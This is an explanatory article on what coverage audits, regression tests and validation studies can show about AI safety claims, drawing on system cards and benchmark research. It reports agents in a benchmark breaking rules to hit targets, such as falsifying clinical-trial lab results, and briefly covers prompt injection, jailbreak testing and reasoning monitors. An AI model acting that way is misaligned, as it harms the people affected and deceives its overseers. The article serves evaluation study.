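# Coverage audits, regression tests and validation: what each can support in an AI safety claim

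## What are coverage audits, regression tests and validation studies?

Companies that develop AI, and companies that sell products to make it safer, publish claims about the safety of their systems. A safety claim is a statement that a named system has a safety property, for some population of uses and under some conditions. For example, a developer might claim, "This chatbot rarely gives instructions for self-harm to adults who write to it in English." The evidence for such claims is mostly test results. Someone gives the system a set of inputs, a grader (a person or another AI model) decides which outputs count as failures, and the developer reports the share that passed. Large developers gather these figures in a system card, a report on safety testing that they publish with a model.

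A reader of such a document may want to know what the developer tested, whether anything that used to work has got worse, or whether a system that scores well also behaves well after public release. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

A *coverage audit* compares a set of tests with a list of what the developer ought to test, and reports which items the tests cover and which they miss. The auditor can do this without running the model, so an audit can find that the tests cover the whole list without showing whether the model passes any of them.

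A *regression test* is a fixed set of cases that the developer reruns after a change to check whether the system behaves worse than an earlier version did. The result applies only to those cases and that change.

A *validation study* examines whether a test result tracks the outcome it stands for, in the setting where people will rely on the result. For a safety test, that outcome, called the criterion, might be the rate of harmful replies after release. Unlike a coverage audit or a regression test, a validation study must measure the criterion itself or something closer to it than the test.

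Suppose a firm keeps 500 test prompts for its customer-service chatbot and uses them in a coverage audit, a regression test and a validation study. For the coverage audit, an employee sorts the prompts against the firm's list of 20 hazards and finds that three hazards have no prompt. For the regression test, the firm reruns the prompts after updating the underlying model and finds six failures on prompts that the old version handled properly. For the validation study, several versions later, staff read random samples of real conversations from each version and check whether the versions that scored better on the prompts also gave fewer harmful replies.

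### Where the words come from

These terms come largely from software engineering, and their meanings have changed in AI. *NIST Special Publication 500-234* (Wallace, Ippolito and Cuthill, 1996), a guide to checking health-care software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists coverage analysis among the common techniques. It defines coverage analysis as measuring how much of a program's structure a set of tests has exercised, for instance the percentage of its statements, branches or lines. A tool can count the total number of these in a program. But a language model runs much the same code whether the prompt is about baking or nerve gas, so its coverage has to be measured against a list that people draw up, such as a list of hazards, languages or kinds of attack.

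Wallace and colleagues define regression testing as retesting after a significant code change to verify that the software still meets its requirements. AI system cards more often compare a model's score with the previous model's, which is a lower standard wherever the previous model performed poorly.

Engineers usually distinguish validation from verification with two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits to the computer scientist Barry Boehm in 1984. Verification asks "am I building the product right?" and validation asks "am I building the right product?" According to NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, engineers verify a product by proving that it meets every "shall" statement in its requirements. They validate it by showing, under realistic or simulated conditions, that it does its intended job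 in the intended environment. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a future standard on AI testing takes its definitions of both terms from the quality-management standard ISO 9000. It adds that nobody can validate a system without knowing the use case, the context and the requirements of the organisation that will use it.

By these definitions, most of the safety testing in system cards is verification. The developer writes a policy on disallowed content, and the grader checks outputs against it. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance on assuring autonomous systems, takes the same approach. It has the developer define safety requirements and then show that the model satisfies them, using test data that has sufficient coverage and does not overlap with the training data. A model can pass all these checks and still do harm if the policy omits that harm or the test prompts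 look little like what people write.

The word "validation" is also ambiguous. Engineers validate a product, whereas psychologists and medical researchers more often validate a test, by checking that its scores mean what people take them to mean. A validation study as defined above examines a test. Both senses are involved when a developer argues that a system is fit for use because it scored well, since the argument holds only if the score is associated with fitness for use. Machine learning has a third sense, in which a "validation dataset" is data that developers hold back from training and use to tune a model or choose between versions. ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria for AI, notes that industry uses "validity" and "validation" for different things.

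Standards bodies have not settled the vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) includes coverage measures for AI tests, while Part 3 of the series covers verification and validation and Part 7 covers red teaming. NIST notes in its outline that people use some key terms, such as "red teaming", inconsistently even within AI. In August 2026, NIST was still requesting comment on what testing, evaluation, validation and verification mean, alongside its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). No standard appears to define coverage audit, regression test and validation study together. The three-way division is this reference's own working scheme, and all three terms are used more loosely elsewhere.

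### A system card, sorted

OpenAI released the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* on 5 March 2026, alongside a model that reasons at length before it answers. The card contains all three kinds of evidence, but the evidence varies in strength, and the headings rarely match the kind of evidence under them.

The first results come from "challenging prompts", which OpenAI drew from real conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well. It chose hard cases because recent models had scored close to full marks on its older tests, leaving little room to measure change. GPT-5.4 Thinking does about as well on these prompts as its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, with statistically significant gains on self-harm and non-violent illicit activity. In the scheme above, this is a regression test. It cannot give a failure rate for ordinary use, and OpenAI warns readers not to treat its results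 as one. Even the comparison between versions may favour the newer model, because the prompts were chosen for older models' weaknesses and could miss new ones.

For the "representative prompts", OpenAI took deidentified conversations that broadly represented recent traffic to GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model write a new final reply to each before release, and labelled those replies automatically. From these it estimated that 99.9534 per cent of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, so about 47 in 100,000 would not. This estimate is about a target population, the uses that a safety claim covers, rather than just the cases in the test. However, OpenAI used the estimates "primarily as a check for potentially concerning regressions", explaining that traffic drifts over time and that testers cannot faithfully reconstruct every context in which people use the product.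 It also expected a lower rate of violations in actual use, because the estimates leave out the other safety layers around the model. The separate research behind the method is a validation study, because it compared such estimates with what happened after release. The table in the card applies that research to one new model.

The card's tests of prompt injection support much less. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to override what the user or developer asked for. OpenAI reports better resistance in email connectors and slightly worse resistance in function calls. But both test sets are splits of the data it used to train the model, and OpenAI states that they do not represent the model's ability to generalise to new attacks. Even if no example appears in both the training and test portions, the attacks in both come from the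 same pool. The tests are therefore regression tests on known attacks, and they show roughly whether the training worked.

Coverage comes up mainly in the sections on cybersecurity. OpenAI studied past incidents of severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. It matched a benchmark to each skill and listed what the benchmarks miss. The "capture the flag" puzzles follow pre-scripted attack paths. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and OpenAI ran only 34 of its 40 challenges because of technical problems. The third benchmark's simulated networks lack the active defences of a hardened target. Listing these gaps amounts to a coverage audit, though OpenAI does not call it one. Because of the gaps, OpenAI treats excelling on all three benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for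 "High" cyber capability. It still applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule the capability out.

OpenAI aimed for broad coverage in a second cyber test, which measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. It combined production data with synthetic data to include relevant situations that are rare in actual use, and drew some scenarios from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The card gives no count of the situations included, so readers cannot tell how much coverage OpenAI achieved. The reported results serve as a regression test because they compare GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking. From the older model to the newer one, the score rose from 0.966 to 0.978 on the production data and fell from 0.993 to 0.987 on the synthetic data, a drop that OpenAI calls acceptable.

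The most direct check of a test against real-world results is in an appendix on the smaller model GPT-5.4 mini, added on 17 March. OpenAI had to decide whether mini could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It had scores on four benchmarks and a randomised trial of GPT-5 and other companies' models. In the trial, novices attempted virology tasks in a physical laboratory, some with the internet alone and some with language models as well. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group. The researchers concluded that there was a gap between computer benchmarks and real-world usefulness. The trial came much closer than any benchmark score to measuring practical help to novices, and its result counts against using the benchmarks as a substitute.

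OpenAI concluded from the trial that GPT-5 had not reached its "High" threshold in biology, and then that mini had not either, because mini's benchmark scores are close to GPT-5's. The second conclusion is weaker because it relies on the kind of benchmark whose link to laboratory success the trial had put in doubt, and because the comparison depends on how refusals are counted. Mini scores below GPT-5 on three of the four benchmarks if refusals count as failures, and above it on three of the four if they count as successes. The inference may well be sound, since a benchmark can be good enough to compare two similar models without being good enough to predict what novices will manage with them. But it rests on judgement, and OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment" at this point.

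Other tests sometimes include smaller pieces of validation. For its test of gender stereotypes, OpenAI uses an older model, GPT-4o, as the grader and notes that its ratings were consistent with human ratings, which helps validate the grader. The company then divides the score by ten to estimate the expected rate of bias because, it says, it chose prompts an order of magnitude harder than normal traffic. This factor of ten stands in for a validation study, and the system card reports no new check of it for the new model.

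Grader problems can also make a regression test unreliable. One part of the card reports how well a second model can spot misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.4 Thinking's written reasoning. On two groups of tests, this monitor scored substantially lower than it had with GPT-5 Thinking. When staff manually reviewed the samples, they often found that the monitor and the answer grader were judging different things. In one group, the monitor had flagged reasoning that used a planted hint, while the grader detected no effect of the hint on the final answer. OpenAI concluded that much of the drop may be due to flaws in the evaluation, so it remained uncertain whether the model had become harder to monitor. In April, OpenAI said it would leave both groups out of future cards until it had fixed them.

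### One dataset, several uses

A test's name is a poor guide to the kind of evidence it provides. Some developers deliberately move tests from one use to another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, separates capability evals, which should start with a low pass rate and give a team something to improve, from regression evals, which should pass nearly every time. Once an agent passes most of a capability set, the set can "graduate" into the regression suite. The tasks stay the same, but the team now uses them to check whether the agent still does them reliably, rather than whether it can do them at all. To classify a result, readers need to know how the developer chose the cases, what it compared the score with, and what conclusion it drew.

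Other kinds of evidence appear alongside these three, and most contribute to at least one of them. In red teaming, people or automated attackers search for ways to make a system fail. This can prove that a failure exists, but finding none doesn't show how often the system fails in ordinary use. Developers often turn successful attacks into regression tests. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, deriving a new test from red-teaming exercises for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse.

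Capability tests measure what a model can do, including what harm it could help cause. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on capability, because better prompting or further training might bring out more. A low score therefore supports a safety claim only if there is some evidence that the test would have found the capability and that the capability matters for the harm in question.

Experts use their judgement to draw up the list for a coverage audit and to weigh conflicting results, as in the decision on GPT-5.4 mini. Their judgement can be well informed, but it does not provide the missing measurement.

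Certification is a formal statement that a product or a test meets a standard, and it can show no more than the standard requires. Wallace and colleagues describe a narrower kind, test certification, which confirms that the reported results are the actual results and that the delivered software is identical to the software that was tested. This has some relevance to AI models because companies update them after launch. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch.

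Incident monitoring records failures after release. It can provide the criterion for a validation study, but only for failures that someone notices. It also provides new cases for regression tests. Anthropic's training page *Continuous evals in CI* recommends adding a test for each production incident and keeping it in the suite.

### "Regression testing" and "validate" in the GPT-6 Astra overview

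OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, uses "regression testing" in the ordinary engineering sense, for tests to make sure that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated two days earlier, says the purpose of this work is to make sure that earlier jailbreaks "remain covered". "Covered" here means that the defences still hold against known attacks, and does not refer to a list of what ought to be tested.

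The sentence in the overview also reports new rounds of automated red teaming, with the company's latest attacking models, "to validate our improvements". New attacks are better evidence than a rerun of old ones, and OpenAI's longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes some account of this. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets came from an attacking model that had produced no training data for Astra. Another test used attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation. They were also held out from training and were quite different from the attackers used in it. These results can show more about unfamiliar attacks than the prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which came from the training pool.

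None of it is a validation study, because the company has no criterion to check its results against. It does not compare its attackers' success rate with the amount or severity of misuse after release, and it could not have done so on the model's launch day. "Validate" here means something like "confirm", a common usage in both ordinary English and engineering.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had used "validated" more strictly. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the representative-prompt method to make forecasts and describes the approach as "more thoroughly validated" by research, and that research did check forecasts against rates in production. A reader of both documents could reasonably assume that the improvements in Astra had been checked in a similar way. "Tested against new automated attacks" would have described the work without implying that.

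## What does a coverage audit show?

A coverage audit has four steps. The auditor chooses a list of hazards, decides which of them each test addresses, counts the hazards that have at least one test, and reports those that have none. The usual summary is a ratio:

coverage = hazards with at least one test ÷ hazards on the list

The firm in the earlier example had 500 prompts and a list of 20 hazards, three of which had no prompt, so its coverage was 17/20, or 85 per cent. The firm can change that figure without changing its tests. Coverage would rise if a manager thought the list was too detailed and merged each untested hazard with a similar tested one. It would fall if a colleague noticed that every prompt under "fraud" was about phishing emails and split fraud into four types.

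| List | Hazards listed | Hazards with a prompt | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Three untested hazards merged into tested ones | 17 | 17 | 100% |
| "Fraud" split into four types, one of them tested | 23 | 17 | 74% |

The 500 prompts are the same in every row, and all three lists are defensible. A coverage figure therefore means little to a reader who can't see the list, and figures from different lists are not comparable. The minimum of one prompt per hazard is also a choice, and requiring ten could only lower the firm's score or leave it unchanged.

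### Choosing a list and sorting the tests

Published audits have the same problem. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, used a list of risks drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The list divides the same risks into 4, 16, 45 or 314 categories, depending on the level of detail. They compared three safety benchmarks with the 45-category version, which they considered a good balance between specific and general. HarmBench covered 12 of the 45 categories, HEx-PHI covered 23 and SALAD-Bench covered 32. None of the three covered automated decision-making, such as ruling on a loan application, although regulators in the EU, the US and China all address it.

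A benchmark could fully cover the four-category version with four well-chosen prompts, but covering the most detailed version would require prompts in all 314 categories. Zeng and colleagues later wrote a benchmark from the detailed list, and its 5,694 prompts cover every category, as expected of a benchmark written this way.

The level of detail in the categories can matter for safety as well as for the score. In a test of 22 models, the models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders, but all three topics belong to the same one of the 45 categories. A benchmark with prompts about suicide alone would count as covering the whole category and miss the lower refusal rate for cutting. However, more detailed categories leave fewer tests in each and make it harder to decide where each test belongs.

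Deciding whether a benchmark covers a risk takes judgement, and auditors differ in how well they check those decisions. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 40 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act through tools such as email or a command line) with a list of ten risks. For each benchmark, the first author marked every risk as a stated target, incidentally tested, or absent. Three language models then reviewed the completed table and suggested no change to 99.1 per cent of its cells. The researchers warn that this figure probably overstates the table's reliability, because the models saw the existing answers. Having two people sort the benchmarks separately would have been a better check.

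### Bench-2-CoP

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) carried out a much larger audit in *Bench-2-CoP*. They checked each of 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks against a list in the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The list names 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and 9 propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), that developers should consider when they assess the most serious risks of general-purpose models. More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and most of the rest came from BBQ, a test of social bias.

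The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the questions. To choose it, they labelled 597 questions by hand and compared three models' labels with their own. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Gemini scored highest, with 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. The averages give each benchmark equal weight whatever its size, and one question can count under several headings. No question concerned evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research, or collusion or conflict between AI systems.

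By the simple ratio, the six benchmarks cover 17 of the 22 items, or 77 per cent, but these include autonomy, with only five questions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with only 17 questions. Large counts can also overstate coverage. MMLU supplies 88,648 of the questions on hallucination, mostly because the sorting treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, even if the model simply lacked the information. Another 9,502 questions count towards processing images, sound and other media, but most are pure text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram in words. Prandi and colleagues point out both problems, and argue that the real gaps are larger than their figures suggest because the counting is so generous.

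The zeros also need careful interpretation, because the researchers chose mainly from benchmarks that five large developers report, and most of these test general knowledge and reasoning. An exam in 57 academic subjects, for example, is not designed to test for self-replication. The researchers excluded coding benchmarks, which they judged to have little direct relevance to safety. Their survey of developers' documents listed tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, but these are not among the six benchmarks audited. They acknowledge that developers also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from outside groups.

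Li and colleagues reached a different result with a different set of benchmarks. They rated coverage of "autonomy and control risks", which include self-replication and resistance to human oversight, as moderate to high. Both audits can be right. *Bench-2-CoP* is good evidence that developers cannot use the six benchmarks it audited to show that they have assessed the risk of losing control of a model, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone tests for that risk.

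The check against human labels also supports the zeros less strongly than the other results. The model found five questions on autonomy among 194,955. At that rate, a random sample of 597 would contain about 0.015 of them on average, so the researchers had almost no chance to test whether the model recognises such questions. The agreement scores come overwhelmingly from common categories. The zeros are still plausible, given what the benchmarks were written to test.

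### Hazards missing from the list

An audit cannot reveal a hazard that the list omits. The test writers may not catch it either, because they and the list writers often draw on the same earlier research and publicised incidents.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people understood the risks they test. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) test only risks that their writers defined in advance, with triggers such as a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that people have anticipated but don't fully understand, often by generating attacks automatically. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers know well but seldom treat as safety problems, such as the drop in performance when a model meets data unlike its training data. Only two could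 find risks that nobody had foreseen.

A fixed test of a known risk is still useful, and a regression test needs one. But a developer could run most of these benchmarks, match them to a list of known risks and report high coverage without looking for new risks.

Yu and colleagues also report that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34 per cent) specify the risks they uncover. They recommend that every benchmark state which risks it covers, which it excludes and what it assumes about how people will use the system. Without such a statement, an auditor has to work out a benchmark's scope from its prompts.

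### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Software engineers have studied this question for decades using code coverage, the share of a program that a set of tests runs. A test cannot find a bug in code it never runs, so more coverage ought to help. But larger sets of tests usually have higher coverage, and they might find more bugs simply because they contain more tests.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, separated the effect of coverage from the effect of the number of tests. They took five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code, and drew 31,000 random sets from the developers' own tests, with 1,000 sets at each of several fixed sizes, starting at three tests. A tool then made thousands of faulty copies of each program, each with one small change, such as "equals" becoming "is greater than or equal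 to". The researchers measured a set's effectiveness by how many faulty copies it caught.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the test sets, coverage and effectiveness generally rose together. Among sets of equal size, the correlation was usually low to moderate, and it varied by program. For the date library Joda Time, controlling for size reduced the correlation from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on set size and the type of coverage. Stricter definitions of coverage did not predict effectiveness any better. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested parts of a program but makes a poor target, because high coverage does not show that the tests are effective.

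Their result is limited because the faults were artificial and few of the test sets reached the very high coverage at which some earlier studies had found the relationship first appears. Other evidence is more favourable. According to the literature review in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues studied the history of two real systems and found a moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in one and a strong one in the other. The review also reports that projects with more coverage relative to their complexity tended to have fewer bugs after release.

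A replication with tests written by language models helps explain why such findings differ. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that, among test sets written by the same model, the correlation between coverage and the detection of real bugs was typically below 0.2. Coverage predicted bug detection better in comparisons between different models' tests. It can apparently help identify which model writes good tests, but is little help in choosing between two test sets from the same model.

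These studies concern code, so they apply to hazard lists only by analogy, but the problem of size applies directly. SALAD-Bench had the widest coverage of the three benchmarks in the *AIR-BENCH* audit, and it pools eight earlier benchmarks. The link between coverage and faults may be even weaker for hazards than for code, because running a line of code at least tests that line, while a single prompt about fraud tests very little of what a model might do when someone asks for help with fraud.

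### Coverage inside the model

Code coverage is of little use for language models, so researchers have looked for other internal parts to count. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number called its activation for a given input. In its basic form, neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test set. This measure is appealing because nobody needs to write a list of hazards.

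The choice of threshold creates a similar problem. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured neuron coverage for one set of inputs to the language model Llama 2 in *Antidote or Placebo?*. Coverage was 97 per cent with a threshold of 0.25, 60 per cent with 0.50 and 37 per cent with 0.75.

They also examined whether neuron coverage and several more elaborate versions of it respond to errors. The classification experiments started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and altered them in two ways. Some alterations, such as changing "How" to "Htow", left the model's answer the same. Other, equally small alterations, such as changing "medicine" to "medicwne", made it answer wrongly. If coverage were a good sign that tests expose errors, the second group should have raised it much more than the first, but the difference was only 0.32 per cent. Almost all of the increase came from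 adding new inputs of any kind.

The same measures were better at detecting variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, they correctly ranked test sets by how widely the texts varied, and in 30 of 33 by how evenly the texts represented different categories. A developer could use them to notice that a thousand prompts are near-copies of one another. Ren and colleagues used models of at most 7 billion parameters, including BERT and GPT-2. These are small and old by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models.

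Prompts that don't test safety can still raise a safety test set's coverage score. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added harmless prompts, which don't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, to sets of harmful ones. The average of five neuron-level coverage measures rose by 21.6 per cent on one benchmark and 43.3 per cent on another.

Wei and colleagues propose counting only internal activity related to safety. Their method records a model's activity on 100 harmful prompts, extracts the main patterns and checks how many of them a test set activates. On the first benchmark, adding harmless prompts raised the combined score by only 0.76 per cent. The method looks promising on the three 7-billion-parameter models in the main experiments. But someone has to choose the 100 harmful prompts. Wei and colleagues sample them from the categories of harm they want to test, so the method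 still starts from a hazard list.

### Using coverage to direct testing

Engineers who verify computer chips and self-driving cars rely heavily on coverage, though they know it is an imperfect measure. In coverage-driven verification, they use it mainly to decide what to test next. For a self-driving car, they describe situations along several dimensions, such as weather, type of road and the behaviour of other drivers. They combine these into cells, such as "heavy rain at a roundabout", and generate many simulated drives for each cell, varying everything else at random. They record how often they tested each cell and how often the car failed. They then add tests where there are few, investigate the failures, revise the dimensions when a failure shows that something is missing, and repeat.

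The chatbot firm could do something similar. Its 20 hazards, 10 languages and 3 conversation lengths make 600 combinations, more than its 500 prompts could cover. Engineers often start by covering only pairs of values from different dimensions. The firm would have 200 pairs of hazard and language, 60 of hazard and length, and 30 of language and length. Since each prompt covers one pair of each type, 200 well-chosen prompts could cover them all. The firm might find that it has 40 English prompts about self-harm and none in Polish, which it could not have learned from its original score of 85 per cent.

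Google similarly shows code coverage to programmers as they work, according to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*. Its engineers later developed "Productive Coverage" because ordinary coverage treats all untested code as equally important. In an evaluation across four programming languages, the newer method measurably improved test quality.

This practice is compatible with the findings of Inozemtseva and Holmes, who also recommend using coverage to find neglected areas. The method works because engineers act on the gaps and examine the failures, and a company that publishes only the final percentage leaves out both. The case for using it on language models still rests largely on analogy. Roads have fairly few features that matter, whereas conversations can vary in far more ways, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The method also suits accidents better than attacks, because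 an attacker may look for the cell with the fewest tests.

### Gaps, failure rates and the scope of the claim

An audit gives its strongest evidence when it finds a gap. If the auditor has the firm's complete set of tests and none of them concerns medication advice, the firm has no test results to support a claim about medication advice. Anyone with the list and the prompts can confirm this. The chatbot may still handle such questions well, because training on other topics may carry over, but the firm would need other evidence to claim that it does.

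Knowing that a hazard is covered supports much less, because coverage is the same whether the chatbot passes or fails the tests. Even with the pass rate, the firm could not calculate a failure rate for ordinary use, because the coverage ratio gives every hazard equal weight. The three untested hazards might account for one in a thousand harmful conversations, or for half of them. To estimate a failure rate, the firm would need results from cases that represent how people use the chatbot, with enough cases to detect rare failures. It would also need reason to believe that the prompts labeled "self-harm" measure how the chatbot handles self-harm, which is a question of construct validity.

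A coverage audit can give a full score against a list of hazards that doesn't match the safety claim. *Silent Success* (2026) examines nine cases in which a check supported a weaker claim than the one people drew from it, including a software release that passed on checks that never ran. The paper surveys existing tools and finds none that establishes whether a check examines the same set of things that the claim is about. In seven of the nine cases, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the mistake. The chatbot firm can make a similar comparison by reading its hazard list next to its safety claim. If the claim covers customers in ten languages and the list doesn't mention language, the firm could reach 100 per cent coverage by testing only in English.

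## What does passing a regression test show?

Suppose the chatbot firm's coverage audit finds that the firm has no test for medication advice. The firm writes some test prompts, and the chatbot passes. After the next update, the firm will want to check whether the chatbot still passes.

To run a regression test, the firm first fixes the prompts, the grader and settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model). It then runs the old and new versions of the model on the same prompts and compares the results case by case. It uses a threshold chosen in advance to decide whether to release the update.

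In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) built these steps into a tool for programs that classify text. The tool stores the test cases with a digital fingerprint that exposes any later edit. It also keeps the accepted version's answers as a baseline and sends a pass or fail signal to release software. When a new version passes and the developer accepts it, its answers become the next baseline.

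The firm has to freeze more than the prompts. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the model, preprocessing, scoring code and test settings as parts of a single version, so changing any of them creates a new one. If the firm changes its model and its grader together, it can't tell which of them moved the score. It also needs to rerun the test whenever it introduces a new model, prompt template or reference document. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) points out that new templates or documents can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code.

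A single threshold for the average score would let gains in one area hide losses in another. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that must meet three separate requirements: pass more than 95 per cent of tests on database code, format every output correctly and commit no security violations. *AgentAssay* (2026) calls a drop a regression only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. This stops trivial drops from blocking a release, but it also means that a small suite can fail to flag a large drop. If the old version passed 20 of 20 cases and the new one passes 17, the drop is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p is about 0.12).

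The result also depends on the baseline. If the firm allows a fall of one point per update and compares each version only with the one before, ten updates could all pass while the score falls by ten points in total. Comparing only the first and latest versions would catch that fall but could miss changes in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which compares how well models' code works with how secure it is, reports that for three model families such a comparison would show the gap narrowing and miss that it had widened in between.

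### Negative flips

Suppose the firm now has 1,000 cases. The old version passed 800 and the new one passes 820. The score rises from 80 to 82 per cent, but the case-by-case results are less reassuring.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old version failed | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 60 cases and broke 40. Each of the 40 is a *negative flip*, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as a share of the cases the old version got right:

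negative flip rate = newly broken cases ÷ cases the old version passed = 40 ÷ 800 = 5%

Dividing by all 1,000 cases would give 4 per cent, so a reader needs to know which denominator a developer used.

The average also doesn't show which cases changed. The update might have fixed 60 needless refusals to explain the refund policy and broken 40 replies to customers in distress. The chatbot would then be more helpful but less safe, even though its score went up.

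### Paired comparisons and repeated runs

Because both versions answered the same prompts, the firm can set aside the 900 cases on which they agree and test only the 100 that changed. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the standard method for doing this, McNemar's test. If each changed case were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 5.7 per cent of the time, so the improvement just misses the usual 5 per cent cut-off. If the firm ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from separate sets of prompts, a gap of this size would appear to arise by chance about 25 per cent of the time. Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive because it removes the variation caused by differences in prompt difficulty.

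McNemar's test compares the number of cases fixed with the number broken, and it assumes that each case's result would be the same on a rerun. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the model can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose the new version is identical to the old one, and each fails each of the 1,000 cases 10 per cent of the time. With one run per version, about 90 cases (0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000) will look newly broken and another 90 will look fixed.

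Developers can reduce this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely word at each step. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) warns that answers can still vary with how the server groups requests. The better remedy is to run each case several times on each version and compare the pass rates.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran each of 2,000 exam questions ten times on successive versions of two small open models. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but while 11.0 per cent of the questions reliably improved, 10.3 per cent reliably declined, meaning that the change was larger than the estimated run-to-run noise. A single run at temperature zero missed 179 of the 425 questions with a reliable change. Of the 329 questions it flagged as changed, 83 had no reliable change.

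The noise estimate is probably too low for some questions, because the average includes many questions that the models always got right or always got wrong. For the Llama pair, a change of 20 points counted as reliable. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time. However, Cacioli reports finding even more change when using separate estimates by difficulty, and the median shift among the flagged Llama questions was 50 points, which would seldom happen by chance. The main finding probably holds, but the exact percentages are less certain.

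Developers can group related cases when running every case repeatedly costs too much. *CASPER* (2026) describes an argument for tracking regressions in "slices" of similar cases, since a single failure may be due to chance and an overall score is too coarse. The firm could report results for its self-harm prompts as one slice and its refund prompts as another.

### How often updates make things worse

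In July 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested a tool called Alteron on four versions of a text classifier, produced by retraining the model, distilling it into a smaller one and then compressing that. Alteron altered test sentences in ways that should not change the classifier's answer, such as adding a space or a typo, or that should change it predictably, such as adding a negation. It counted only sentences that both versions being compared had classified correctly before the alteration, so mistakes on the original sentences did not affect the comparison.

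In 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46 to 73 per cent on the original sentences. But on the sentences that both versions had classified correctly, the share of answers that stayed the same when a space was added fell from 69 to 45 per cent. The count of 16 depends on the tool's adjustable threshold. The models tested were BERT-type classifiers, which are much simpler than chatbots.

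Updates to current AI agents also have mixed effects on safety. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families, using 40 scenarios, each in two wordings, in which an agent could meet a target by breaking a rule. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial could reach its quota by falsifying their laboratory results. The rate of serious violations fell in five families and rose in four. Two of the rises were clearly larger than sampling noise. The rate rose from 40.0 to 62.8 per cent between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3 to 21.2 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

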